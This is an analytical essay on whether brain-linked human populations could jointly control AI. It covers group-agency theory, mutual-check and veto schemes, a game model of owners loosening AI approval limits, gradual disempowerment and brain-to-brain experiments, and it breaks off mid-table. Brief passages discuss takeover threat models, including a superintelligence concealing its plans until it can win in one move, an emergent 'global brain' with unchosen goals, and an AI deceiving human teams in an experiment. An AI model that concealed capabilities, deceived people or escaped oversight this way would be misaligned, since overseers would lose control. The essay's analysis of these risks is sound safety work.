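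The philosopher Carol Rovane identifies an agent with a rational point of view, according to Roelofs in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*. A rational point of view is a set of thoughts and intentions that includes a commitment to some project requiring many coordinated activities, and with it a commitment to make the whole set rationally coherent. In her view, the boundaries between bodies don't determine where one agent ends and the next begins, and several people who shared a rational point of view would be one agent.

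Billions of linked people could qualify as one agent if they made controlling AI their common project and resolved their conflicts about it as one person would. The link would let them see these conflicts but would not make them willing to resolve them. If they succeeded completely, Rovane would count them as one agent with billions of bodies.

Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert study the more modest case of people who act together while remaining separate agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* introduces the subject with an example from John Searle. When it starts to rain in a park, people run to a shelter. On another day, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance, and only the dancers are acting together.

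Bratman explains the difference by how people's intentions fit together. If Ana and Ben share an intention to paint a house, each intends that they paint it and that their detailed plans be compatible, and both know this about each other. If Ana plans to paint it all green and Ben plans to paint it all purple, they don't yet share the intention. But they can have different reasons for painting it, just as rival parties can pass a law together even though each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

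An interface might make billions of people aware of one another's intentions, which is very hard today. But even if they all intended to direct AI together, they might have incompatible plans for how to do it.

Gilbert's conditions are stricter. People become jointly committed only when each openly expresses readiness to commit, and nobody can then withdraw or significantly change the commitment unless the others agree. An interface could let eight billion people express their readiness, but anyone who later wanted to leave would need everyone else's agreement. The encyclopedia notes that some may find this requirement implausible, and a weaker condition might let people leave when circumstances changed.

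The population could meet Bratman's conditions and still not be a group agent. Pettit points out that people who are fully aware of each other's intentions may agree to follow the majority on every question, and their group can then end up with contradictory positions.

Members of a group agent also need not share its goals. In an example from the encyclopedia, the United States increases funding for physics to win the space race. A graduate student contributes to the effort by taking the money, doing research on rockets and teaching engineering, but cares only about having a career and paying the mortgage. This is a difficulty for Musk's 2016 claim that merging with AI would solve the control problem because "we are the AI, collectively". People could be parts of a system that included AI without sharing its goals, let alone choosing them.

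### Judging from the outside

Interpretivists think that being an agent just means being something that others can successfully interpret as one. Daniel Dennett's well-known test is that something has beliefs and goals if we can usefully predict a wide range of its behaviour by assuming that it has them. Deborah Tollefsen applies this approach to groups.

List treats successful prediction only as evidence that something is an agent. He argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. For example, economists assume that firms pursue profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He concludes that this gives us a provisional reason to believe such groups really are agents.

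A linked population whose preferences cycled from medicine to energy to space travel and back would do badly on Dennett's test. Someone who assumed it had a fixed goal would often mispredict its next choice, while someone who knew the order of the votes could predict it easily. A population with a premise-based rule might do much better.

But a population could also pass because an AI removed the contradictions from its instructions. From outside, the people and the AI would look like one coherent agent, even though the coherence came from the AI. List's own three conditions have the same limitation, because they concern whether a group has beliefs and goals and acts on them, not where those beliefs and goals came from. A population might therefore clearly be a group agent and still not control AI.

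List also suggests that we can see group agents as a kind of AI that runs on "social" hardware instead of electronics. If so, the single-agent version of Musk's proposal would put one artificial agent in charge of another, and people would need a way to control the first. Controlling a group agent can be difficult even when it is a company. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List takes this as a reason to hold companies themselves responsible.

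Sceptics deny that group agents exist. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that when we say a group believes something, we are speaking indirectly about what all or most of its members believe. The worker-owners are a problem for his view, since their company acts on a judgment that none of them holds.

Kirk Ludwig has a more flexible explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that a sentence like "we stopped the system" means that there was a single event and each of us was an agent of it. On this view, "we" doesn't refer to a large agent made of people. A sceptic could similarly say that the worker-owners were three people who followed an agreed procedure, which led them to buy the guard.

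If Ludwig is right, billions of linked people would not be an agent, and no better device could make them one. They could still direct AI together, in the sense that each contributed to the same instructions, but those instructions could still be contradictory. An AI that received Ana, Ben and Cleo's three majority judgments would face the same contradiction whether or not the group was a fourth agent.

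### A classification of collective minds

None of these theories was designed for people whose brains are connected. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, argue that prominent accounts of collective agency fit such people badly. They classify technologies for collective minds on two scales. Directness is the extent to which a technology acts on the brain itself, without relying on speech or writing. Directionality depends on how many ways information flows: from one sender to one receiver at the low end, and among all participants at the high end. The extremes give four types:

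| Type | Directness | Directionality | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiMind | low | low | many social media and messaging platforms |
| UniMind | high | low | most current links between brains |
| NetMind | low | high | "swarm" software that combines many users' judgments |
| MacroMind | high | high | largely undeveloped |

UniMinds and MacroMinds each have a weak form, in which people collaborate, and a strong form, in which the link between them creates a new joint entity. A population that only sent votes through implants would be closer to a NetMind, but it would be closer to a MacroMind if the implants also wrote signals into everyone's brains.

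A NetMind needs a computer, which Lyreskog and colleagues call the Organizer, to organize what people send and work out a result. They say it could be anything from a simple algorithm to an advanced AI. The better the Organizer is at its job and the more people take part, the harder it may be to find out why it reached a decision. Perhaps nobody in the network would feel they had made the decision. Lyreskog and colleagues also suggest that a computer that was not an agent might become one with the support of the people connected to it. The single-agent version requires that nobody own the combining step, but in a NetMind the Organizer carries out that step.

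Lyreskog and colleagues object that existing theories, including Bratman's and Searle's, require people to intend to act together, or at least to feel that they are doing so. People with linked brains might do neither. In one experiment, three monkeys with linked brains moved a marker to a target to earn a treat, though none could do it alone. The monkeys didn't know that the others existed, but Lyreskog and colleagues think they solved the task as a collective.

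This is a good objection to using Bratman's or Searle's theory for every kind of linked group. A defender of either theory could reply that the monkeys didn't act together, and that the experimenters' equipment combined three separate efforts. The objection also applies to Pettit's requirement that people take part knowingly.

It is a much weaker objection to List's three conditions, which don't mention what members intend or feel. List allows that some members may contribute to a group's actions "unwittingly or involuntarily". His argument from explanation suggests that there is no need to assume a fourth agent in the monkey case, because three animals that each want a treat, plus the equipment that combines their signals, are enough to explain how the marker moves. If a linked group pursued the same goals through many different tasks, and no member's own goals could explain this, List would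 have reason to call it an agent.

The claim that existing theories don't fit is also partly true by definition. Lyreskog and colleagues define a Collective Mind as a network that, among other things, challenges existing models of collective action and decision-making. A network that List's theory fully described might therefore not count as a Collective Mind.

They are more convincing about strong MacroMinds. List's theory assumes that we can tell a group's members apart and identify who contributed what. If a thought formed across several brains, we might not know whose it was, or who should be held responsible for the resulting action.

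### In defence of a hivemind

Some philosophers would welcome minds that are hard to tell apart. In 2021, John Danaher and Steve Petersen defended what they call the hivemind society. As Lyreskog and colleagues describe it, how much of a hivemind a society is depends on how far its members pursue common goals and how far they share sensations and experiences. Danaher and Petersen argue that more of both would bring greater intimacy and help people achieve their goals. They also think it would free people from an individualism that makes them favour themselves, and that people who no longer saw themselves as separate could be perfectly impartial.

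Lyreskog and colleagues are not convinced that this would follow, and note that a collective mind could be partial too. A hivemind might be fair to all its members and still neglect people who had refused an implant, which would matter a great deal if it controlled a powerful AI.

Danaher and Petersen's ideal of the hivemind involves "eliminating the distinctions between different agents". If this happened completely, billions of people would no longer have separate wills to combine.

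### Separate minds or one mind

If augmented humans try to act as one agent while remaining separate minds, they can disagree in the ways that make groups contradict themselves. Fusing into one mind would remove this problem, but a single mind would then control AI. In Musk's analogy, that mind would be a lone Superman, and everyone's safety would depend on its character.

In List and Pettit's theory, people who stay separate can still form a consistent group agent if they let the group overrule them on some questions. The drawbacks are that somebody has to design and run the procedure for doing so, and that the group may order things that most or even all of its members oppose.

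Another reply is that people could fuse only partly. Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who use brain implants to become "hyper-married" and think only in terms of "we". Bettie concludes that they don't need bread. Alfie knows that they do, and his knowledge directly corrects her thought. She then decides that they should buy some, and because Alfie's body is nearer the shop, her decision makes his legs walk to the bread aisle.

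If two people, Alfie and Bettie, had linked brains, Rovane would see one agent with two bodies. Roelofs thinks there could be three agents: Alfie, Bettie and the couple. The links between the two brains would probably be slower and less reliable than the links within each, so each brain would still have its own, more tightly connected point of view. If Alfie cared more about speed and Bettie about certainty, they would often reach different conclusions. They might even struggle over which way to move one of their bodies.

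Roelofs makes a good case that a group can be one agent while its members remain agents too. But the couple still has to settle the conflicts that show Alfie and Bettie to be separate agents. Partial fusion might reduce the problem of combining judgments, but it would not remove it. If Alfie and Bettie struggled over a body, the one with the stronger signal might win. If a population settled conflicts this way, people with better implants would have more power, and so would whoever supplied the implants.

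Two minds could fuse to many different degrees. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, describe a range of couples. "Connected companions" only text and call each other. A "harmonized pair" shares some thoughts and emotions directly, but the two remain distinct people who can control the link. A "singular duo" has merged into one new psychology. The degree of fusion depends partly on how stable the link is, how much voluntary control each person keeps, and whether either needs the other's brain for tasks such as recalling a memory.

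A population of harmonized people might be the most promising compromise. They could pool their knowledge but keep their own values and the power to disconnect. This would reduce their disagreements about facts, such as whether a system was safe. They could still disagree about whether its benefits justified a release, so contradictions would remain possible. They would also lose some of the protection of having separate minds, because a false signal in the shared pool could mislead everyone at once. Some degree of fusion might keep both problems small, but the devices needed to test this don't exist.

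The boldest reply is that a single brain also has to combine conflicting processes. Zohny and Savulescu say that we could see an ordinary mind as a merger of "mini-minds" that handle functions such as language, emotion and memory. The clearest evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers asked each half of one boy's brain separately what he wanted to be, they got "racing driver" from the right half and "draftsman" from the left.

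We treat a brain whose two halves are connected as belonging to one person. More than forty years ago, the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that implants could let different people exchange information as smoothly as those halves do. Roelofs argues that, for all we know, each of us may already be a group agent made of smaller agents.

People contradict themselves fairly often and are still agents. Pettit expects an agent to be rational only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions. A population that contradicted itself no more often than a typical person might direct AI about as coherently as a typical person.

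This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the impossibility theorem rules out group agents, though List and Pettit never claimed that it does. It does less to support spreading control of AI over many people. The theorem applies to groups that give every member an equal say, and we have no reason to think that a brain gives its processes equal treatment or owes it to them. A population could copy the brain by giving some people's signals more weight, but it would then give up the equality that made the proposal attractive. A faction could also gain a great deal by taking over a population's AI, whereas no part of a brain could gain much by taking over at the expense of the rest, because the parts live or die together.

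## Whether control of AI needs a single group agent

In the mutual-check version of the proposal, people don't have to combine their wills, so the difficulties of doing so don't matter. For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo might each have a powerful AI. If Ana's starts doing something dangerous, Ben and Cleo use theirs to stop it. They can disagree about everything else. If this works for billions of people, the population never has to act as one agent, so it doesn't matter that it would be an incoherent one.

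This is the best reply to the incoherence argument, and it is older than Neuralink.

### From OpenAI to defensive technology

When Musk, Altman and others launched the research company OpenAI in December 2015, its press release described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). This does not require people to combine their wills. The press release originally said "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced that wording on the day of the launch, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. OpenAI's website now omits "safely", which had allowed for the possibility that only a little distribution is safe.

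Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He thought "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than everything else. In an essay on Wait But Why, Urban compared advanced AI to a magic wand. He wrote that if a lab published its discoveries, thousands of inventors would be close to finishing their own wands, built for different purposes, when the first one was ready. He conceded that the discoveries would help bad people too.

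Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has developed the idea furthest. He calls his approach d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't hand power to a central authority. He also hopes brain-computer interfaces will help create a superintelligence made of tightly coupled machines and people, so his long-term aim resembles Musk's.

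In a later essay, reported by ForkLog, Buterin says every serious project should have a "decentralization model" as well as a business model. His example is Lido, a pool that controls 24 percent of the currency people have committed to securing Ethereum. He considers it no threat because many independent operators run it. In April 2026 he was still debating concentrated power and open source, with the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

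### Stopping, choosing and planning

How much agreement people need depends on what they want to do with AI. They need the least agreement to stop a dangerous action. Suppose nobody can release an AI system unless Ana, Ben and Cleo all approve. Ben and Cleo refuse for different reasons, so the system stays in the lab. The group can't contradict itself, because a veto leaves it with a single yes-or-no question.

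Buterin has sketched a veto of this kind for emergencies. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every machine, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI started to look dangerous.

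Under this design, the hardware switches off if the three bodies disagree. One body could keep it off for a year by withholding 52 signatures in a row, whatever the other two wanted. It could also demand favours in return for signing. Buterin himself calls the scheme a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. A veto is also only as safe as switching the hardware off. If hospitals and power stations depend on the hardware, the three bodies have to choose between the danger of leaving it running and the danger of shutting it down.

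Choosing one course among several is harder. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can each veto one project in the cycle between medicine, energy and space travel. Ana rules out space travel, Ben rules out energy and Cleo rules out medicine, so no project is left.

A defender of mutual checks would say that Ana, Ben and Cleo don't have to choose between their projects. Ana's AI can work on medicine, Ben's on space travel and Cleo's on energy, and they can trade the results. This works when the projects don't interfere with each other, and it may well cover most of what people want from AI. But people would still need common rules for choices that affect everyone, such as what to do about the climate and how much freedom to give their AIs.

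Pursuing a plan for years requires even more consistency, because each decision has to fit the earlier ones. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom imagines that making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A veto could delay the AI for those six months, but it wouldn't get the work done. Somebody would have to pay the researchers, decide what counted as success, and stick to that decision when the results were disappointing. One well-run institution could do this even if the rest of humanity didn't form an agent. But the institution would be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, and people would need a way to control it.

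### A game about restraint

Mutual checks also depend on people's willingness to restrain themselves and each other. Suppose that ten people each have an AI that waits for its owner's approval before it acts. Any owner can loosen this limit and let the AI act alone, which is faster and worth 3 points to that owner. But each loosening also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost all ten owners 100 points each. On average, then, each loosening costs every owner 1 point. (For simplicity, the risks just add up.)

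| How many of the other nine loosen | Payoff for keeping the limit | Payoff for loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

An owner scores 2 points more by loosening their limits than by keeping them, whatever the others do. The game's only equilibrium, where no owner can gain by changing only their own choice, is therefore for all ten to loosen. Each ends up with −7, although each would have had 0 if all ten had kept their limits.

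If each owner stood to lose more than 300 points in a catastrophe, the added risk to themselves would outweigh the gain from loosening the limit, and nobody would loosen it. But this motive weakens as control spreads. Suppose there are eight billion owners with much weaker AIs, and each loosening adds only a billionth of a percentage point to the risk. If everyone loosens, the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent. Yet if loosening still gains an owner 3 points, they would have to lose more than 300 billion points in a catastrophe for their own added risk to outweigh that gain. A single owner who faced the whole 8 percent would keep the limit even if they stood to lose only 100 points, because loosening would gain them 3 points but lose them 8 on average.

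Enforcement changes the outcome of the ten-person game if the average penalty for loosening is more than 2 points. If inspectors catch half of the owners who loosen, a fine of more than 4 points is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 points.

The owners might be able to enforce the limit themselves. Preventing one neighbour from loosening reduces an owner's risk by 1 point, so it is worth doing if the effort is a burden of less than 1 point and nobody else will do it. Among eight billion owners, it reduces an owner's risk by only a billionth of a point, and hardly anyone would bother. If the ten owners play the game every year and can see what the others do, they could also threaten to loosen their own limits once anyone else does. The first owner to loosen would then gain 2 points that year and lose 7 in every later year. But carrying out the threat would endanger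 everyone, and one owner who didn't care about later years could trigger it.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* makes a similar objection to Buterin's approach, arguing that incentives often shape culture, so a culture of building only defensive technology may not last if people have reasons to abandon it. Buterin does propose to change the incentives. People harmed by an AI could sue whoever was using it or, since users may have little money, the companies that supplied or developed it. He would also consider making people liable if an AI took over their equipment on the way to causing a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers. He admits that lawsuits don't restrain militaries. They also can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the courts, so lawsuits over earlier, smaller accidents would have to change behaviour.

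Augmentation could make people more or less likely to follow a rule that they must approve each of their AI's actions before it acts. An interface that recorded whether they had approved each action would make violations easier to catch. But the faster the AI became, the more its owner would lose by making it wait for approval, and the more reason they would have to break the rule.

The mutual-check version therefore needs an enforcer, but not a common will. In Bostrom's most hopeful scenario, many AIs with different goals compete for human customers as companies do, and none can seize control alone or in a coalition. He too doubts that this balance would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs. The alternative he describes is like seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the great powers and humans as small principalities hoping to ally with the winning side.

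An enforcer has a much smaller job than a population that directs all AI. It has to define what counts as a loosened limit and catch people who loosen theirs, and it can leave nearly everything else to individuals. This makes it less likely to contradict itself. But it still has to apply its rules consistently for years, and anyone who took control of it would gain power over everybody's AI.

### When attack is easier than defence

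In the game, the added risk from each loosening depends on how well people can defend themselves against other people's AIs. This table varies only that risk and keeps the ten owners, the 3-point gain and the 100-point loss from a catastrophe the same.

| Risk added by each loosening | What a well-informed owner does | Result for that owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | loosens | 2 |
| 1 percentage point | loosens | −7 |
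| 5 percentage points | keeps the limit | 0, minus 5 for each careless owner |

When defence is easy, mutual checks work without an enforcer. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60 percent of people respond by wearing a mask, or by staying home if they test positive, and that is enough to stop the disease even though the rest ignore the advice.

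When attack is easy, people can't protect themselves by being careful. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He imagines an elite in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize nuclear weapons, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine and post the instructions to every household. The bomb destroys the hemisphere if the builder makes any mistake, and this happens within a week.

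Levy had asked Musk and Altman about a Dr. Evil who misuses AI. Alexander was more worried about a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother with safety, than about Dr. Evil. A third character, Dr. Good, tests an AI for as long as it takes. If Dr. Good publishes everything along the way, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the AI on before the tests are finished, so the most careless person in the world decides for everyone when it is switched on.

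Adding people makes this worse. If each owner independently has a 1 percent chance of being that careless, the chance that at least one is careless is about 10 percent among ten owners, 63 percent among a hundred, and over 99.99 percent among a thousand. Bostrom similarly argues that a large enough pool of competitors would probably include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards. In a close race, the others could not pause, or use a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, without falling behind. He also worries about technologies that strongly favour attack, such as a microbe that is cheap to engineer and far too expensive to guard against. If many independent groups could make it, one of them would eventually release it, if only by accident.

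Altman's hope that many AIs would stop a bad one has further problems. Bostrom points out that having many competing modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same published code might also share the same flaw, so Ben's and Cleo's AIs could fail at the same time as Ana's. Greater variety would reduce this risk, but open development may reduce variety by letting everyone copy the same design.

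Buterin accepts much of this. He thinks that spreading technology without strengthening defence invites either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. His dispute with Bostrom is mostly about whether people can make defence easy enough in time. Bostrom thinks that some arrangement for robust global coordination may be preferable for reducing the risk of extinction, and that it might be easier to set up if there were fewer powerful actors.

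Alexander has since become less worried about distribution. In 2015 he granted that distribution would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he is neutral about open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. He explains that his earlier objection assumed anyone with the right algorithm could build the most advanced AI. Training turned out to require enormous computing power, so Dr. Amoral can now use a downloaded model but can't easily improve on it.

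Alexander estimates that open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years, which would give defenders some warning. He also expects governments to ban open models quickly if criminals do serious damage with them. This may be right, but it is a reason to trust governments to react rather than to think that individuals with AI will keep one another in check. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, which would try not to alert anyone until it was ready to win in a single move.

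### Aims that nobody chose

Mutual checks depend on people's AIs staying separate, since Ben's AI could hardly be relied on to restrain Ana's if both were parts of the same system. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that they may not stay separate. As AI services become more capable and exchange more data, some could form a "global brain", a worldwide network that adapts to its surroundings and develops goals of its own. People would be nodes in this network, exchanging information with it through brain implants or just their phones. Services from competing companies might organize themselves into a larger system that nobody designed, and existing methods for aligning a single AI might not work on it. Schneider calls this the AI Megasystem Control Problem.

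Schneider believes that many people are already nodes and that AI is already capable enough. She is less sure that any existing network counts as a global brain, partly because such a system could have hidden abilities, but she thinks one is likely within five to ten years if current trends continue. Her main argument concludes only that connected people become part of the network. Showing that the network's goals would be harmful, or that people could not change them, requires further argument.

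We may not need to suppose that a network has goals. If a million AI assistants, each told to save its owner money, all switched to the same cheap supplier, its competitors could close and leave it with a monopoly that none of the owners wanted. The assistants' instructions would explain everything that happened, so by List's standard we would have no reason to treat the network as an agent with its own aims. The owners would still face a monopoly, though, and no assistant would have done anything dangerous that a neighbour could have stopped. A regulator could break up the monopoly, but only if it still had the knowledge and power to do so.

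### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also hand over control gradually, with no attacker to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as accumulated delegation, in which people and institutions pass important decisions to AI because it seems more capable or efficient. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which humans could challenge those decisions. The loss becomes permanent only if people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence.

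*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how one person who relies on an AI adviser could become disempowered. It compares what the person could achieve alone at the start with what they can achieve as the relationship develops. Under the model's assumptions, a person can lose the ability to get what they want without the adviser even if their goals never change. Limiting the adviser's influence from outside the relationship would also limit this loss.

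There is already some evidence of heavy reliance on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. In some, the assistant wrote a complete script for a personal decision that depended on the user's values, and the user appeared to follow it word for word. In the data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, for unclear reasons. These findings are about individuals and don't establish that humanity as a whole is losing influence.

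A brain interface could make such reliance harder to notice. Musk told Urban that when a person's AI solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it themselves. Someone who experienced all the AI's advice as their own thinking would have little reason to ask whether they were still in charge.

Competition between societies may not correct the problem either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* cites an earlier argument that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive because they depended on human labour. If AI did the work instead, a culture could neglect its people and still prosper.

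Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline leave out the people who would resist it. In the two accounts he examines most closely, feedback only makes matters worse. Real societies also produce feedback that slows a trend, as people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. The development of AI could therefore take a different path or reverse. He gives a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, though he doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

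His objection gives less support to the mutual-check version, because the resistance he describes is collective. One person who gives up their AI adviser may fall behind neighbours who keep theirs. If ten people gave up their advisers together, each would be tempted to start using theirs again, and they would need a way to hold one another to the agreement.

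## Experiments that connect several brains, and the security of the link

Both versions of Musk's proposal assume devices that can do far more than today's. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies. The US Food and Drug Administration had also approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a company can use to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* cautions that the approval covers only the trial and that the implant is still experimental.

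In one trial described on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page, people with paralysis in all four limbs control a computer and a robotic arm. In another, software tries to decode words from the thoughts of people with severe speech impairments. A planned trial would send signals into the brain to restore some vision, an approach the company has so far tried in a blind cat. The page gives no data rates.

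All of these trials are for people with serious disabilities. No healthy person has been reported to have an implant that links them to an AI system in the way Musk proposed. The trials aim to restore abilities that most people already have, so they can't show whether an implant would help a healthy person express decisions faster. They also connect each person only to that person's own equipment. Experiments that link several people have used equipment outside the skull, and the links have lasted only for a laboratory session.

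### Three people and a falling block

The best-known of these experiments is *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), from the University of Washington. It divided 15 healthy volunteers into five groups of three, with each member of a group in a separate room. Each group played a simplified version of Tetris, in which a block falls towards a row with a gap in it. The group had to decide whether to turn the block upside down to fill the gap. Two players, the senders, could see the whole screen. The third, the receiver, made the decision but could not see the gap.

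Each round went as follows:

1. Each sender looked at one of two flashing lights, one for "rotate" and one for "don't rotate". The lights flashed at different rates, 17 and 15 times a second.
2. Electrodes on the sender's scalp picked up brain activity at the same rate as the light. This way of recording the brain is called electroencephalography, or EEG. A computer compared the two rates for about ten seconds to work out which light the sender had chosen.
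3. The computer sent the answer over the internet to a magnetic coil held against the back of the receiver's head. For "rotate", the coil gave a pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light. For "don't rotate", the pulse was too weak to cause one.
4. After a pulse for each sender, the receiver chose an answer by looking at flashing lights too.

The block then dropped halfway. The senders saw what the receiver had done, and everyone could correct a mistake in a second round.

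The groups placed the block correctly in 81 percent of trials on average, or 13 out of 16, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Jiang and colleagues did not test the same people pressing a key or talking, which would almost certainly have been quicker. A sender transmitted at most one bit every ten seconds, about a hundredth of the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for ordinary human behavior.

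Jiang and colleagues also tested whether receivers could tell a reliable sender from an unreliable one. In each group, the software picked one sender at random and reversed that person's answer in 10 of the 16 trials. Over the session, the receivers' decisions increasingly agreed with the reliable sender's answers, while their agreement with the unreliable sender's showed no similar rise. Reliable senders conveyed about 0.34 bits per decision and unreliable ones about 0.05, where 1 bit would be perfect communication.

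This gives some hope that linked people could spot bad information, but the receivers were helped by feedback, since everyone learned after each trial whether the block had filled the gap. A population deciding whether an AI system's benefits justify its release would not be told the correct answer afterwards.

The "bad" senders had also done nothing wrong. They looked at the light they meant to choose, and the software changed their answers before they reached the receivers. The receivers learned to distrust honest people and could not find out that the link was at fault.

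### Monkeys and rats

Researchers have gone further with animals, because they can put electrodes inside the brain. The three monkeys mentioned earlier, who moved a marker without knowing of each other, come from a line of research at Duke University. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), two or three monkeys in separate rooms moved a virtual arm on a screen by brain activity alone.

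The researchers tried several ways of dividing control. In one experiment, a computer averaged two monkeys' signals. In another, one monkey controlled movement from side to side and the other controlled movement up and down. In the most difficult version, the arm moved in three dimensions and each of three monkeys controlled two of the dimensions, so every dimension depended equally on two animals. Over 11 sessions, the trio raised its share of correct trials from 20 to 78 percent.

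Between the trio's first and last sessions, rewarded trials in which all three monkeys contributed rose from 7 percent of the total to 50 percent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to teamwork, because each monkey had already mastered the task on its own. This teamwork required very little of the monkeys, though, since each saw its own target and earned a reward by moving towards it when the others did.

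The monkeys' equipment only read brain signals. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) also sent signals into rats' brains by stimulating the area that handles touch. They then decoded each rat's response and could pass the result to other rats. They compared linked rats with single rats, and with sessions in which the rats received no stimulation.

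| Task | Linked rats | Single rats | No stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two patterns of stimulation apart | 74% | 61% | 54% |
| Pass a pattern through three rats and back to the first | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| Classify two patterns, then a third that depends on them | 45% | 30% | 23% |

The linked rats did better in every row, partly because the computer had more brain cells to read, so a lapse by one rat mattered less. The decoding software also gave more weight to the most informative cells and could adjust the weights during a session. The rats therefore had unequal influence, which depended on how the software weighted their cells.

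Of these experiments, the third task comes closest to a set of connected questions. In one variant, three rats "forecast" the weather. One rat received a pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received patterns for air pressure. If the computer decoded "temperature rising" and "pressure falling", it gave all three rats the pattern for "rain more likely". Otherwise it gave them the pattern for "rain less likely". The whole sequence was correct 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without stimulation.

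The forecast has the same logical form as the release example, since rain becomes more likely exactly when two conditions both hold. But the computer determined whether each condition held and derived the conclusion from them, as a premise-based rule would. The rats had no views about rain that could conflict with the result.

### Pooling people's brain signals

Researchers working with human volunteers have mostly tried to improve group decisions by reading brain signals, without sending any into the brain. They can average everyone's raw signals into one "group EEG", feed features of all the signals to one program, or decode each person's signals separately and combine the results by a vote. Voting often works best, according to the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*.

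Systems that read people's votes directly from their brains did worse than an ordinary vote, as Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*. The computer sometimes misread what a person wanted, whereas people who press a key almost never give the wrong answer by accident. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, therefore let people vote by hand, used their brain signals and response times to estimate how sure they were, and gave more weight to the surer votes.

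Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017) tested this in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*. They showed ten volunteers pictures of penguins for a quarter of a second each and asked whether there was a polar bear among them. Each volunteer did the task alone, and the researchers then combined the recorded answers into every possible group. Weighted votes beat majority voting in groups of three and in groups with an even number of members, but only matched it in groups of five, seven and nine. Much of the advantage came from ties, which majority voting could break only by chance.

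In a second experiment, the volunteers also stated how confident they were. Weighting votes by stated confidence did nearly as well as using brain signals, but did better in groups of five and seven. Asking people how confident they are may therefore provide much of the benefit.

In a third experiment, pairs saw each other's answers and confidence after every picture and then answered again. They got 34 percent of their first answers wrong, compared with 19 and 23 percent in the experiments where people worked alone. Their second answers were no better, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The experiment had only seven usable pairs, and they were different people from those who worked alone, so communication may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people decide better when they share more.

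Bhattacharyya and colleagues used military scenes. Ten people watched dark video of a corridor or an outpost and judged whether a figure wore a helmet or a cap. Individually, they were right on average 80 percent of the time in the corridor and 86 percent at the outpost. The researchers again assembled the groups afterwards, with two to eight people in each. Group decisions that weighted votes by brain signals, response times and stated confidence were more accurate than majority voting or always following the most accurate member.

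The most relevant successor, *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), tests what happens when an AI misleads everyone at once. People in virtual reality watched drone footage in poor light while an AI gave them cues that were sometimes wrong. The researchers then simulated teams of eight from the recordings and combined each team's answers in several ways.

| Rule for teams of eight | Accuracy in all trials | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
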